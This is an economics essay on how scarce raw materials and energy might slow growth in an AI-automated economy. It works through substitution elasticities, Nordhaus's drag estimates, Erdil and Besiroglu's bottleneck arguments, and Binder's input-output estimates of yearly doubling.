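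In Forethought's July 2026 interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the physicist and biosecurity researcher Damon Binder makes a more cautious claim. He estimates that a self-replicating economy could double about once a year, and argues that scarce raw materials are not "a hard barrier". This claim about raw materials, like the claim that resources never capped GDP, is compatible with a substantial slowdown. Grilo (2026), in a forum post sharing the interview, accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

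An essay prompted by an earlier MacAskill interview gives reasons on both sides. It says MacAskill regards the Earth's resources as a meaningful but temporary constraint, which resources from space could eventually relieve. It also says manufacturers waste a lot of material. Some aircraft parts start as a block of metal 20 times heavier than the finished part, so better methods could in principle cut the metal needed by 95 percent. This saving could happen only once and would cover a little over four doublings of production.

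Recycling, another of the essay's suggestions, works poorly in a fast-growing economy. If machines last ten years and production grows by 3 percent a year, perfect recycling of old machines supplies 74 percent of the material for new ones. If production doubles every year, it supplies only 0.1 percent, because so few machines were made ten years earlier. Shorter-lived machines would help, and Binder expects a fast-growing economy to use cheap, disposable infrastructure. But even if machines lasted only two years, recycling would supply just 25 percent of the material when production doubles every year. The essay concludes that resource limits would almost certainly affect the timing of a takeoff, and leaves open whether technology could remove those limits before they slowed the takeoff.

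## How much can a scarce resource that is hard to replace slow growth?

Most of the calculations so far used the Cobb–Douglas function, in which labour and capital can replace any resource without limit. But a furnace needs ore and a motor needs electricity, however many workers and machines are available. A resource that is hard to replace limits output if people cannot gather more of it. If they can, growth need not stop, but more labour and capital must go into gathering the resource.

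### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily firms can replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose energy doubles in price relative to labour and capital. If firms respond by halving the energy they use per unit of labour and capital, σ is 1, and energy's share of spending stays the same. If they cut that energy use by only 29 percent, σ is 0.5, and energy's share rises. If they cannot cut it at all, σ is 0.

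The Cobb–Douglas function always has a σ of 1. A more general formula allows other values, and for a σ of 0.5 and a resource share that starts at 5 percent it becomes

1/Y = 0.95/K + 0.05/R

Here K is the labour and capital not used for gathering, R is the flow of resources, and K, R and output Y all start at 1. If R is fixed, the last term stays at 0.05 however large K becomes, so output can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times its starting level.

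| Labour and capital | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Resource share if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.90 | 10% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 79 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 708 | 19.6 | 98% |

The two economies are almost the same size after labour and capital double, but one is 36 times larger than the other after these inputs have grown a thousandfold.

The ceiling on output is very sensitive to σ. If the resource's starting share is ρ, the ceiling is ρ^(−σ/(1−σ)) times present output. With a 5 percent share, output can rise to at most 160,000 times its present level if σ is 0.8, but only 2.1 times if σ is 0.2.

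*Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) gives the general result that if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below one and technology does not favour any particular input, the share of the slowest-growing input rises towards 100 percent. Output ends up growing only as fast as that input, so it stops growing if the input is land and shrinks if the input is a fuel that people use in ever smaller amounts.

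Nordhaus was criticising *The Limits to Growth* and its 1992 sequel. The original 1972 study used a computer model of the world economy to predict collapse within a century. Both works left out continuing technological progress and allowed little substitution for scarce inputs, so some form of decline was unavoidable. The model's designers doubled its resource stocks in one test, but this did not change either assumption. In the sequel's main scenario, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 percent over the next three decades, which did not happen.

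In the formula above, doubling both K and R doubles output for every value of σ. If people can gather more of the resource, with gathering returns θ of 1, an economy can keep K and R growing together and so grow exponentially, even if nothing can replace the resource.

### Growth with fixed proportions

The extreme case is a σ of 0, where each unit of output needs fixed amounts of everything. Suppose that a unit of yearly output needs 1 unit of labour and capital in the rest of the economy and 0.05 units in gathering. Total labour and capital is then 1.05 times output. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output and nothing wears out, it grows at

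s / 1.05

With s at 20 percent, that is about 19 percent a year. If gathering becomes ten times harder, each unit of output needs 0.5 units of labour and capital for gathering, and growth falls by 30 percent, to s/1.5. If gathering becomes a hundred times harder, growth falls by about 82 percent, to s/6.

The next table compares this economy with two others that can replace the resource more easily. All three start with 4.8 percent of their labour and capital in gathering.

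| Labour and capital needed per tonne | Yearly growth if σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 10 times as much | 17.1% | 15.7% | 13.3% |
| 100 times as much | 15.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 times as much | 13.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

Even if nothing can substitute for the resource, most of the growth remains when gathering becomes ten times harder. This supports the takeoff argument over a moderate range of difficulty. An economy that could otherwise double every year would still grow by 30 percent a year if gathering became 35 times harder.

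Depreciation worsens the slowdown. If 5 percent of labour and capital wears out each year, the economy with fixed proportions stops growing when gathering is 60 times harder than now, because all its investment goes to replacing what wears out.

Growth can also stop without depreciation if gathering keeps getting harder. Suppose the labour and capital needed per tonne rises in proportion to total past extraction. After long growth at 3 percent a year, that total equals about 33 years of extraction at the present rate. Each further year's worth then adds 0.05/33 to the labour and capital needed per unit of output, while reinvestment adds 0.2 to the supply of labour and capital for each unit of output. Without better technology, output levels off when the added supply only just meets the added need, at 0.2 × 33/0.05, or roughly 130 times its present level.

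Where technology improves also matters. If it improves everywhere except in gathering, the 1 unit of labour and capital needed elsewhere shrinks towards zero, but the 0.05 units needed for gathering remain. Growth can then rise no higher than s/0.05, which is 400 percent a year if s is 20 percent. Growth at that rate is still exponential, so output never becomes infinite. If gathering were 100 times harder than now, the limit would be 4 percent a year.

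A singularity therefore requires technology to keep improving either gathering or the output from each tonne. If people cannot gather more at all, only rising output per tonne can produce one. As in the earlier case of research without physical expansion, output then reaches infinity only if research returns φ are above zero. The recent American estimate is −3.

### What the share of spending measures

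In a competitive market, a resource's share of spending shows how much a small change in its cost would affect output. If gathering became 1 percent harder, growth in all three economies in the last table would fall from 19.05 to 19.04 percent. The share is poor evidence about large changes, because the three economies have the same share today and can't be distinguished from one year's accounts, yet their futures are very different. When gathering becomes ten times harder, it still takes 4.8 percent of labour and capital if σ is 1, but 14 percent if σ is 0.5 and 33 percent if σ is 0.

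Using the share to estimate lost output also assumes that people have time to adjust. In the economy with fixed proportions, a sudden loss of 10 percent of the resource flow reduces output by 10 percent, even though gathering uses less than 5 percent of labour and capital. The loss shrinks only as workers and machines move into gathering to restore the flow.

Estimates of the actual share depend on what it includes. In 1992, Nordhaus assumed 10 percent for natural resources and another 10 percent for land, while in 2023 Trammell and Korinek put natural resources below 5 percent. Mining, including oil and gas, produced less than 3 percent of American output in 1979, when oil prices were very high.

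### How the United States responded to expensive energy

The best evidence on substitution comes from the oil shocks of the 1970s. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, studied American use of oil, coal and natural gas from 1949 to 2009. Fossil energy's share of output stayed between about 1 and 5 percent throughout. It was around 3 percent in 1949, declined slightly until the first shock, rose steeply in the 1970s, fell from 1981 until the late 1990s and then rose again.

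Energy's share followed its price closely, roughly doubling when the price doubled. If firms could easily replace energy, they would have used much less of it when the price rose, and spending would have changed little. Hassler and colleagues conclude that the short-run σ between energy and a combination of labour and capital is close to zero, and use 0.02 for their first calculations. At that σ, with a 5 percent energy share and a fixed energy supply, unlimited labour and capital would raise output by only 6 percent.

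Substitution is easier over longer periods. Climate-economy models that advance in steps of five or ten years use a σ of about 0.4 to 0.5, which would raise the ceiling to between 7 and 20 times present output. Sriket and Suen report that studies of labour and energy also usually find a σ below one. In their model, when σ is below one, steady growth requires efficiency-adjusted resource use to grow as fast as efficiency-adjusted labour. If efficiency-adjusted labour grows by 2 percent a year while resource use falls by 1 percent, resource efficiency has to improve by about 3 percent a year.

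American energy efficiency improved once energy became expensive. Hassler and colleagues estimate that energy-saving technology advanced by 0.1 percent a year from 1949 to 1973 and 2.54 percent a year from 1973 to 2009. With σ near zero, their measure is almost the same as output per unit of energy, which rose about 2.5-fold in the later period. When energy-saving technology advanced faster, technology that saves labour and capital tended to advance more slowly, as one would expect if researchers had moved from one to the other.

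Another possible explanation is that the economy shifted towards services that use little energy. Hassler and colleagues checked manufacturing separately and found a similar but smaller change in the 1970s. Their data do not rule out a contribution from imports. A country uses less energy at home if it buys its steel abroad, but the world as a whole cannot save energy that way.

The full model includes directed technical change, meaning that the direction of research responds to scarcity. Without this response, energy's share of output would rise to 100 percent if energy efficiency improved too slowly. With the response, the share levels off at about 7 percent in the main estimate, and consumption keeps growing by about 1.9 percent a year.

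Energy's eventual share of costs depends only on the trade-off between research that saves energy and research that saves labour and capital, not on how much fuel is left. At a 7 percent share, giving up 0.1 percentage points of yearly progress in saving labour and capital adds about 1.3 points to yearly progress in saving energy. Researchers keep moving towards saving energy until its share of costs matches this trade-off.

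Later work by the same economists supports this picture. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), the published version, again finds very low substitution in the short run and much more in the long run. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2022) extends the model to the whole world. The extended model produces a long rise in resource use, volatile prices and fairly stable cost shares, all of which resemble the historical record.

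In a takeoff, energy efficiency may not improve fast enough to keep up with growth. An economy growing by 20 percent a year, with efficiency improving by 2.5 percent, would need about 17 percent more energy each year, doubling its energy use about every four years. Efficiency could improve faster if AI greatly expanded research, but the model cannot show this because it holds total research effort constant. After the oil shocks, though, energy's share took until the late 1990s to come down, even with help from falling prices. An economy that doubled every year would grow a millionfold in that time.

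### Prices and productivity in mining

Long-run prices show whether resources have become scarcer. Nordhaus compiled American prices from 1870 to 1989 and divided each by the average hourly wage in manufacturing. These relative prices fell at least fivefold for oil and coal between 1880 and 1970. For copper, iron ore, lead and zinc, they fell by between 1.6 and 2.4 percent a year over about a century. Even farmland became cheaper relative to wages, by 0.8 percent a year on average after 1890. The exception was standing timber, whose relative price rose by 1.5 percent a year from 1910 to 1986.

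Most of these declines stopped around 1970. Oil prices soared and then fell back, zinc and timber became much more expensive, and most other prices were stable or rose. Nordhaus did not consider this a major turn towards scarcity, partly because nearly all the prices fell again in the 1980s.

Dividing the price of copper by wages shows how many hours someone must work to buy a tonne, which is a suitable measure for an economy of human workers. In an automated economy, a better measure is the price of a tonne in machines. American output per hour grew by about 2.1 percent a year from 1874 to 1989. If wages kept pace, the price of the four metals barely changed relative to ordinary goods, and they became cheaper relative to wages mostly because labour became more expensive. A takeoff would not repeat that rise in the price of labour.

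A steady price in terms of goods is still encouraging, because it means that productivity in mining kept up with productivity elsewhere. This could be because deposits did not become much worse, or because mining technology improved unusually fast as they became worse. The second explanation is less favourable to an economy that grows mainly by copying machines.

Output per hour of work in each industry is a more direct measure, because it falls when miners move to poorer ore unless better technology makes up for the difference.

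| Yearly change in American output per hour | 1947–65 | 1965–73 | 1973–89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron mining | 3.6% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Copper mining | 3.4% | −0.3% | 6.0% |
| Coal mining | 6.1% | −1.0% | 3.4% |
| Oil and natural gas | 3.5% (from 1959) | 4.3% | −3.5% |
| All nonfarm business | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

Copper miners produced about 2.5 times as much per hour in 1989 as in 1973, despite any decline in ore grades. In oil and gas, output per hour fell by 9.3 percent a year from 1973 to 1982, more than halving, and then rose by 3.2 percent a year until 1989. High prices probably led companies to drill prospects that would not have been worth drilling before. A low θ would produce a fall like this. However, output per hour ignores the machinery that these industries use, so it is only a rough measure of how much labour and capital it takes to gather resources.

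Depletion had a modest effect on the economy as a whole. American productivity growth slowed by about 1.5 percentage points between 1948–73 and 1973–80, and studies attributed about a quarter of a point of this to depletion, an estimate that includes the effect of pollution-control costs.

### Estimates of the drag on growth

Nordhaus also estimated how much limited resources would slow world growth between 1980 and 2050. He compared expected growth with growth in a world where every resource remains available in any quantity at its 1980 cost. That world is the case of full gathering, with θ equal to 1, so the difference is the growth lost by falling short of full gathering.

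| Source of drag | Reduction in world output in 2050 | Reduction in yearly growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 3.0% | 0.044 |
| Total | 19.4% | 0.31 |

Energy, minerals and land account for 0.24 of the 0.31 points. The total lowers expected growth from 2.6 to 2.29 percent a year, and growth per person from 1.6 to 1.29 percent. Nordhaus called resources a "small but noticeable" impediment that technology would continue to overcome.

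A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If resources and land each have a share of 10 percent, population grows by 1 percent a year and resource use falls by 0.5 percent a year, technology has to improve by 0.25 percent a year to keep output per person from falling. In rich countries it had been improving by 1 to 2 percent a year.

These figures combine different models, and Nordhaus described them as extremely tentative. The land estimate applied an older American method to the future, and the minerals estimate came mainly from a detailed study of copper. The warming estimate was a compromise between the cost of the damage and the cost of preventing it.

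Weitzman's *Pricing the Limits to Growth from Minerals Depletion* also gives a low figure. It estimates that the world loses the equivalent of about 1 percent of its consumption each year because the Earth's minerals are finite. But it compares the actual world with one that can extract minerals forever at today's rate and cost, so the figure includes the loss from having to extract less in future but not the loss from being unable to extract far more.

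Nordhaus's comparison does allow for growing resource use, but its projections cover only a roughly fivefold increase in output, over 70 years. If the drag from energy, minerals and land took the same proportion of growth in a takeoff, about 9 percent, it would reduce a growth rate of 30 percent a year to about 27. Output would then grow fivefold in about six years, and the estimate doesn't cover growth beyond that.

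### The ecological critique

Some ecologists think economists' low estimates miss how much an economy depends on nature. James Brown, Joseph Burger and their colleagues analyse people with the methods of macroecology, the study of large-scale patterns in how living things use energy and materials. They see economic growth as dependent on a natural endowment that people are using up. If they are right, resources take a small share of spending because people pay to extract them but not to replace them, and the share could stay low until the best stocks are nearly gone.

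In the growth models, this claim means that θ is low and falling and σ is well below one. The evidence for a low short-run σ is strong. Mining provides weaker evidence for a falling θ, because productivity in iron, copper and coal mining grew faster than in the rest of the economy after 1973.

In *The Shifting Boundaries of Sustainability Science*, Matthews and Boltz (2012) replied to the macroecologists from within conservation science. They accepted many of the points about limits, but warned against a view of sustainability that is too deterministic and neglects how much ecosystems and economies change.

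The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen made an older version of the critique in 1971, arguing that all production uses up concentrated energy and ordered materials and must eventually exhaust them. Nordhaus answered that the cost of energy already includes this effect, so counting it separately would count it twice. Georgescu-Roegen also acknowledged that all the Earth's resources are worth no more than a few days of sunlight.

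Energy statistics leave room for disagreement. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* separates growth in energy use into three parts:

growth in energy use = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* calculates that world energy use rose by 2.07 percent a year between 1965 and 2020, roughly tripling. World output rose faster, so although growth has depended on energy, each unit of energy came to support more output.

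*Past world economic production constrains current energy demands* goes further and reports that energy use has stayed in a nearly fixed ratio to all the output the world has ever produced. On this view, today's energy maintains everything that past production built, and better energy efficiency raises energy demand in the long run because it lets civilisation expand faster.

A fixed ratio of energy use to total past output has strange implications when the growth rate changes. After long growth at 3 percent a year, total past output is about 33 years' worth of present output. If output then stopped growing, the total would still rise by 3 percent in the next year, and so would energy use. If growth jumped to 20 percent, output would rise about sixfold in a decade, but energy use would not quite double, because more than half of the total would predate the jump. It is hard to see how six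 times as many factories could run on less than twice the energy. Two quantities that both grew smoothly for decades can keep a steady ratio without one determining the other, so the past ratio is a weak guide to energy use in a takeoff.

### Bottlenecks in an automated economy

Erdil and Besiroglu consider land, energy and physical capital as possible bottlenecks in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They accept that some resource must eventually stop growth, and ask whether this would happen before growth reached 30 percent a year.

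They start with the historical record, in which growth rates have increased by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since farming began. A reader in the Forethought discussion appears to have recalled this figure as growth in the economy's size. One major bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped responding to output. The earlier rule then gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth rates increase by one more order of magnitude.

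Erdil and Besiroglu then lower the estimate after looking at particular resources. They calculate that about a thousand times more solar power reaches the Earth than people use. Their figure for human energy use is about double the usual one, so the true ratio is higher. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. On these numbers, the economy could grow roughly a hundredfold before running short of solar power or land, even without using them more efficiently. At 30 percent a year, that would take just under 18 years.

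Physical capital might also take too long to build. China has sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent, so explosive growth would require economies to expand about twice as fast as the fastest precedent. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is feasible if AI helps to build the capital. They conclude that such bottlenecks are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but list land, energy and capital among the reasons not to be confident that it will happen.

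These calculations measure how much energy and land exist, not how hard they would be to use. Most habitable land already has farms or forests on it, and collecting a large part of the sunlight would take an enormous amount of equipment. In the fixed-proportions example, this amounts to holding the gathering requirement at 0.05 units until the economy reaches the limit. The conclusion probably still holds after some correction for this, since an economy able to double every year could tolerate gathering that was 35 times harder. But an economy whose unhindered growth was only slightly above 30 percent could tolerate only a very small increase in difficulty.

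Another calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu shows the value of moving labour and capital to a bottleneck. Suppose machines make 90 percent of tasks practically free, the remaining 10 percent stay as hard as before, and σ between tasks is 0.5. Output rises 100-fold. A factor of ten comes from the free tasks, and another comes from moving the labour and capital they used to need into the remaining tasks. If the bottleneck were a fixed resource instead, labour and capital could not move into it, and output would rise only tenfold.

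In *The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, disagree about how far such results apply to the real economy. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Assuming AI that can do most or all human work, Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, and Clancy puts it at 10 to 20 percent.

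Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation. Some industries may lack a crucial raw material, such as rare earth metals, and others may lack training data. Crops take time to grow, experiments to run, and regulations to change. Clancy doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but thinks that together they probably would. Industries without bottlenecks might grow explosively, but their products would become so cheap that they would make up very little of GDP. The same effect makes the share of a scarce resource rise when σ is below one.

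Besiroglu replied that a resource could seriously limit growth only if the economy needed it, people could not find a substitute even with advanced technology, and even a huge effort could not increase its supply by something like a factor of ten. Besiroglu had not seen evidence that any particular resource met all three conditions.

The third condition is reasonable for the definition of explosive growth used in the debate. An economy growing by 20 percent a year expands about sixfold in a decade, so a tenfold increase in supply would be enough, though not for the thousandfold expansions that Davidson and Hadshar discuss. The conditions also cover only whether a bottleneck stops growth, but a resource that people can still gather may slow growth a great deal without stopping it.

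Testing one resource at a time also misses Clancy's point that the effects of several scarce resources accumulate. Suppose the 0.05 units of gathering in the fixed-proportions economy are split equally among ten irreplaceable materials. If one material becomes 100 times harder to obtain, growth falls by 32 percent. If three do, it falls by 59 percent, even though gathering each one originally took less than half a percent of the economy's labour and capital.

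Clancy did not estimate how many materials might become that scarce, and admitted relying partly on a general distrust of models that predict a break with experience. Several of the doubts were about what AI could do, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. But more capable AI would ease the doubt about raw materials only if it found substitutes or better ways to mine. Besiroglu ended the debate less confident than at the start, and suggested that any probability from 25 to 75 percent would be a fair reading of the evidence.

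## How fast could an automated economy gather what it needs?

Records of what each industry buys from the others allow a more precise test than general arguments about bottlenecks. Damon Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses these records to calculate how fast mines, power stations and factories could reproduce themselves if machines did all the work, assuming no new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers. The main result, summarised in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), is that physical output could double roughly every year.

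### From purchase records to a growth rate

An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the American table for 2017 with data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. If all industries grow at the same rate g and consumers receive nothing, each product must satisfy

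yearly output = amount that industries use up + replacement of worn-out equipment + g · amount installed as equipment

A small example shows how this determines g. Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy, and nothing wears out. Making one machine a year takes half a machine in the factories and 0.2 units of energy a year. Supplying one unit of energy a year takes two machines in the power stations. To make 100 machines a year, the economy needs 50 machines in factories and 20 units of energy a year, which take another 40 machines in power stations to supply. It therefore adds 100 machines a year to a total stock of 90, so it grows at 111 percent a year. If a unit of energy took four machines instead of two, the economy would need a stock of 130 to make the same 100 machines a year, and it would grow at 77 percent.

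These rates compound continuously, as in the earlier models, so an economy growing at 69 percent a year doubles in twelve months. With hundreds of industries, a computer finds the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it. The table describes today's deposits, so applying it unchanged to a larger economy means setting the gathering returns θ to 1.

### The growth rates

Binder starts with free labour and then adds the costs and delays of a real economy one at a time. The table gives the yearly growth rates after each step for three levels of factory use. The middle column is for factories staffed round the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, and the last is for factories that never stop.

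| Cumulative assumptions | Plants used as now | Staffed round the clock | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 61% | 85% | 138% |
| Robots and computing cost money | 56% | 79% | 126% |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 51% | 70% | 120% |
| New equipment takes 1 month to come into use, buildings 6 months | 45% | 59% | 95% |
| Some output goes to consumption | 23% | 32% | 57% |

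An economy doubles in 1.2 years at 59 percent annual growth and in 2.2 years at 32 percent. Consumption therefore slows growth more than anything else in the table. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment only replaces what wears out. Binder expects competition between firms and countries to push reinvestment much higher, and calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

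The second row assumes a $30,000 robot body and a mid-range estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. Binder's article describes the growth rate as not very sensitive to these costs, even if they were ten times higher. In the series, however, a tenfold increase cuts growth with round-the-clock staffing from 79 to 46 percent. Growth is still fast, but the drop is larger than the one caused by doubling the equipment needed in mining.

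In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from today's 4.7 percent of output to 19.5 percent, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, and the production of basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent. Other industrial countries have similar potential. Using coarser tables and assuming free labour, Binder found growth rates from 39 percent in Germany to 68 percent in France, with the United States at 54 percent.

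### Worsening deposits

An input-output table records the cost of working today's mines and wells, so Binder allows for depletion by raising the amount of equipment that extraction needs per unit of output and recalculating the growth rate. With round-the-clock staffing, growth falls from 79 percent to 70 percent if extraction needs twice as much equipment, to 50 percent if it needs five times as much, to 32 percent if it needs ten times as much, and to 17 percent if it needs twenty times as much.

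These losses are larger than in the earlier fixed-proportions economy, where gathering used 4.8 percent of labour and capital. When gathering becomes ten times harder, growth falls by 59 percent in Binder's calculation, compared with 30 percent in the earlier economy. An economy that could otherwise double in under a year drops to 30 percent growth when extraction needs about a dozen times as much equipment, compared with 35 times in the earlier economy. The losses are larger because extraction starts out as a larger part of a fast-growing economy, which needs far more metal and fuel for its size than one that mostly serves consumers.

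Most of the loss comes from oil and gas. If mining needed 20 times as much equipment only for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, growth would still be 75 percent. Binder also estimates how much more equipment a tonne of each metal would require in a larger economy with today's technology, which implies a value of θ for each metal. For example, if mining ten times as much copper a year needs 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne, it needs 33 times as much in total, and θ is ln(10)/ln(33), or 0.66.

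| Metal | Equipment per tonne if the economy doubles | If it grows fivefold | If it grows tenfold | θ over the tenfold expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 1.0× | 1.1× | 1.3× | 0.90 |
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 0.87 |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× | 0.66 |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× | 0.62 |
| Dysprosium and platinum-group metals | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | 0.54 |

None of the metals reaches a θ of 1, but the most important ones come fairly close. Steel dominates the growing economy, and iron ore is plentiful and does not vary much in quality. Copper is more of a problem because the average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today, and at ten times the present economy miners would have to work ore of about 0.15 percent. The mineralogical barrier lies at roughly 0.1 percent, and below it the energy needed per tonne may jump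 by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The copper estimate therefore may not hold for an economy much more than ten times the present size.

Substitution would soften this. Aluminium already carries most long-distance power, and an aluminium wire that carries the same current as a copper one is thicker but weighs about half as much. Dysprosium, which helps magnets work at high temperatures, is harder to replace, because motors without rare-earth magnets perform worse. Binder estimates that even without substitution, worsening metal deposits would lower the growth rate by only about 2 percentage points over the first several doublings. This estimate answers part of Clancy's worry about many small bottlenecks, but only for the metals Binder examined. One reader of the series calculated that obtaining today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

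The calculation leaves out land. No industry produces it, and the equipment data count only machines and structures, so mines and solar farms in the model can expand without competing for space. The model also treats the economy as closed, so an expanded domestic industry has to supply the minerals that the United States now imports. The 2017 table cannot show what that industry's costs would be at a much larger scale.

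### Oil and its replacements

Binder expects only oil to run short. People have already used about half of the oil that current methods can recover, and 1,500 billion barrels remain. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned in the process. A fivefold expansion would take at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal for much longer, although burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

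Binder stated that oil could not support a tenfold expansion under any assumptions. A reader objected that factories already turn coal and natural gas into liquid fuel, that some of the capital built with past oil no longer exists, and that industry relies less on oil than on other fuels to make steel and electricity. Binder replied that the statement applied only to today's production methods and that many substitutes were available. The oil shortage is therefore a reason to expect higher costs rather than an end to growth.

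An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would grow more slowly. With the equipment costs projected for 2030, Binder finds that growth falls from 79 percent to 50 percent with nuclear power, or to 45 percent with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. An economy that kept using fossil fuels would still grow at 58 percent even if it needed five times as much equipment to extract oil and gas.

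The reader who raised the point about liquid fuel also noted that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power. For example, NLR's *Utility-Scale PV-Plus-Battery*, a cost benchmark from a US government laboratory, describes a solar array with a peak output of 132 megawatts and a battery that can deliver 60 megawatts for four hours, or only 20 megawatts over a 12-hour night. Binder agreed that four hours was not enough and that batteries can be expensive.

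Longer storage could slow growth substantially. Solar power without batteries allows growth of 68 percent in the same calculation, so the first four hours of storage lower growth by 23 percentage points. If each further four hours required as much extra equipment as the first four, 12 hours of storage would reduce growth to about 27 percent, or one doubling every two and a half years. Mixing solar with wind and nuclear power would reduce the need for batteries.

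### How quickly each industry pays for itself

The final part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates each industry's payback time to find which industries limit growth most. Payback time is how long an industry's equipment takes to produce as much of the industry's product as was used to make that equipment, both directly and through the supply chain. In the earlier two-industry economy, each unit of yearly energy supply needs two machines, which took 0.4 units of energy to make. Power stations therefore have a payback time of 0.4 years, and the economy cannot grow faster than 1/0.4, or 250 percent a year. It grows at 111 percent a year because the factories need machines too.

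The next table applies this to an American economy that runs around the clock and has no equipment that only human workers need. The growth rate with current energy sources is higher than before because that equipment is excluded.

| Industry | Payback with current energy sources | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
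| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth of the whole economy** | **115% a year** | **48% a year** |

With current energy sources, no single industry comes close to explaining the overall growth rate. Each could reproduce itself within weeks if other industries supplied everything else for free, but the economy takes much longer because it must expand all of them together. Free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 115 to about 150 percent a year. With solar power, electricity alone limits growth to 64 percent a year, so electricity accounts for most of the slowdown.

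The posts in the series differ considerably on how much switching to solar power slows growth. Here growth falls by 58 percent, whereas in the first post, at projected 2030 costs, it falls by 14 percent without storage and 43 percent with four-hour batteries. These figures are hard to compare directly because the posts use different baselines and cost assumptions. Both can fairly be read as implying a doubling time of between one and two years, before accounting for delays, consumption and longer storage.

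Better technology could make the payback time much shorter. Binder sketches a solar system built for fast reproduction, with panels as thin as agricultural plastic sheeting that need to last only one year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it would repay the energy used to make it in about ten days. If we also count the factories that make it and the time they take to build, its energy supply could double no faster than about every 16 days.

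That figure is a limit on the energy system and not a forecast for the economy. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also thinks complex products such as robots and silicon chips might take longer to reproduce than the energy supply.

### The first doublings

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has plenty of shops, offices and housing but makes few machine tools and hardly any robots. Binder therefore modelled the transition separately, with 71 industries, and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The number of robots would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. At first, investors would compete with everyone else for machinery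 and building work, which would raise the prices of physical goods.

A simpler calculation shows why the first doubling is slow. Suppose investors put a fraction f of today's output into a new automated sector each year, and the sector also reinvests everything it produces and grows at rate g. Its output matches that of the old economy after

T = ln(1 + 1/f) / g

With g at 59 percent, this takes 4.1 years if investors put in 10 percent of output, 7.8 years if they put in 1 percent and 11.7 years if they put in 0.1 percent. A hundredfold cut in outside investment less than triples the time, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own output. Low initial investment therefore mainly delays a takeoff, and does much less to slow growth once the takeoff has begun.

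One commenter thought chip production would be the main obstacle to yearly doubling, perhaps after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chip plants are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more of them at once can make up for long lead times, but conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden within one of the model's broader industries. The aggregate tables are weakest on such bottlenecks, because a single irreplaceable tool can hold up an industry while accounting for little of its spending.

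### Rougher estimates of the doubling time

Before Binder's series, Davidson and Hadshar made two quick estimates for Forethought of how fast robots could multiply with current technology and abundant AI labour. One compares the value that a factory adds in a year with the value of its equipment and buildings. The other compares a productive manual worker's wage with the cost of making a humanoid robot. Both give a doubling time of about a year.

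The two formulas in the appendix are upside down. They divide yearly value added by the value of capital, which gives a growth rate. The time needed is the value of capital divided by yearly value added. The error doesn't matter when the answer is about one, but a factory with $2 million of capital that adds $1 million of value a year would need two years to pay for itself, and the printed formula gives half a year. The dollar units cancel, so both figures can be in millions or both in billions.

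Both estimates also assume that everything the factory or robot earns is reinvested in new capital. If owners spent half of it on other things, an estimate of one year would become two. Binder's calculation makes the same assumption until its final step, so the two sources agree partly because they both assume full reinvestment. But Binder's method also tests whether mines and power stations can expand as quickly as the factories they supply, which the factory estimate leaves out.

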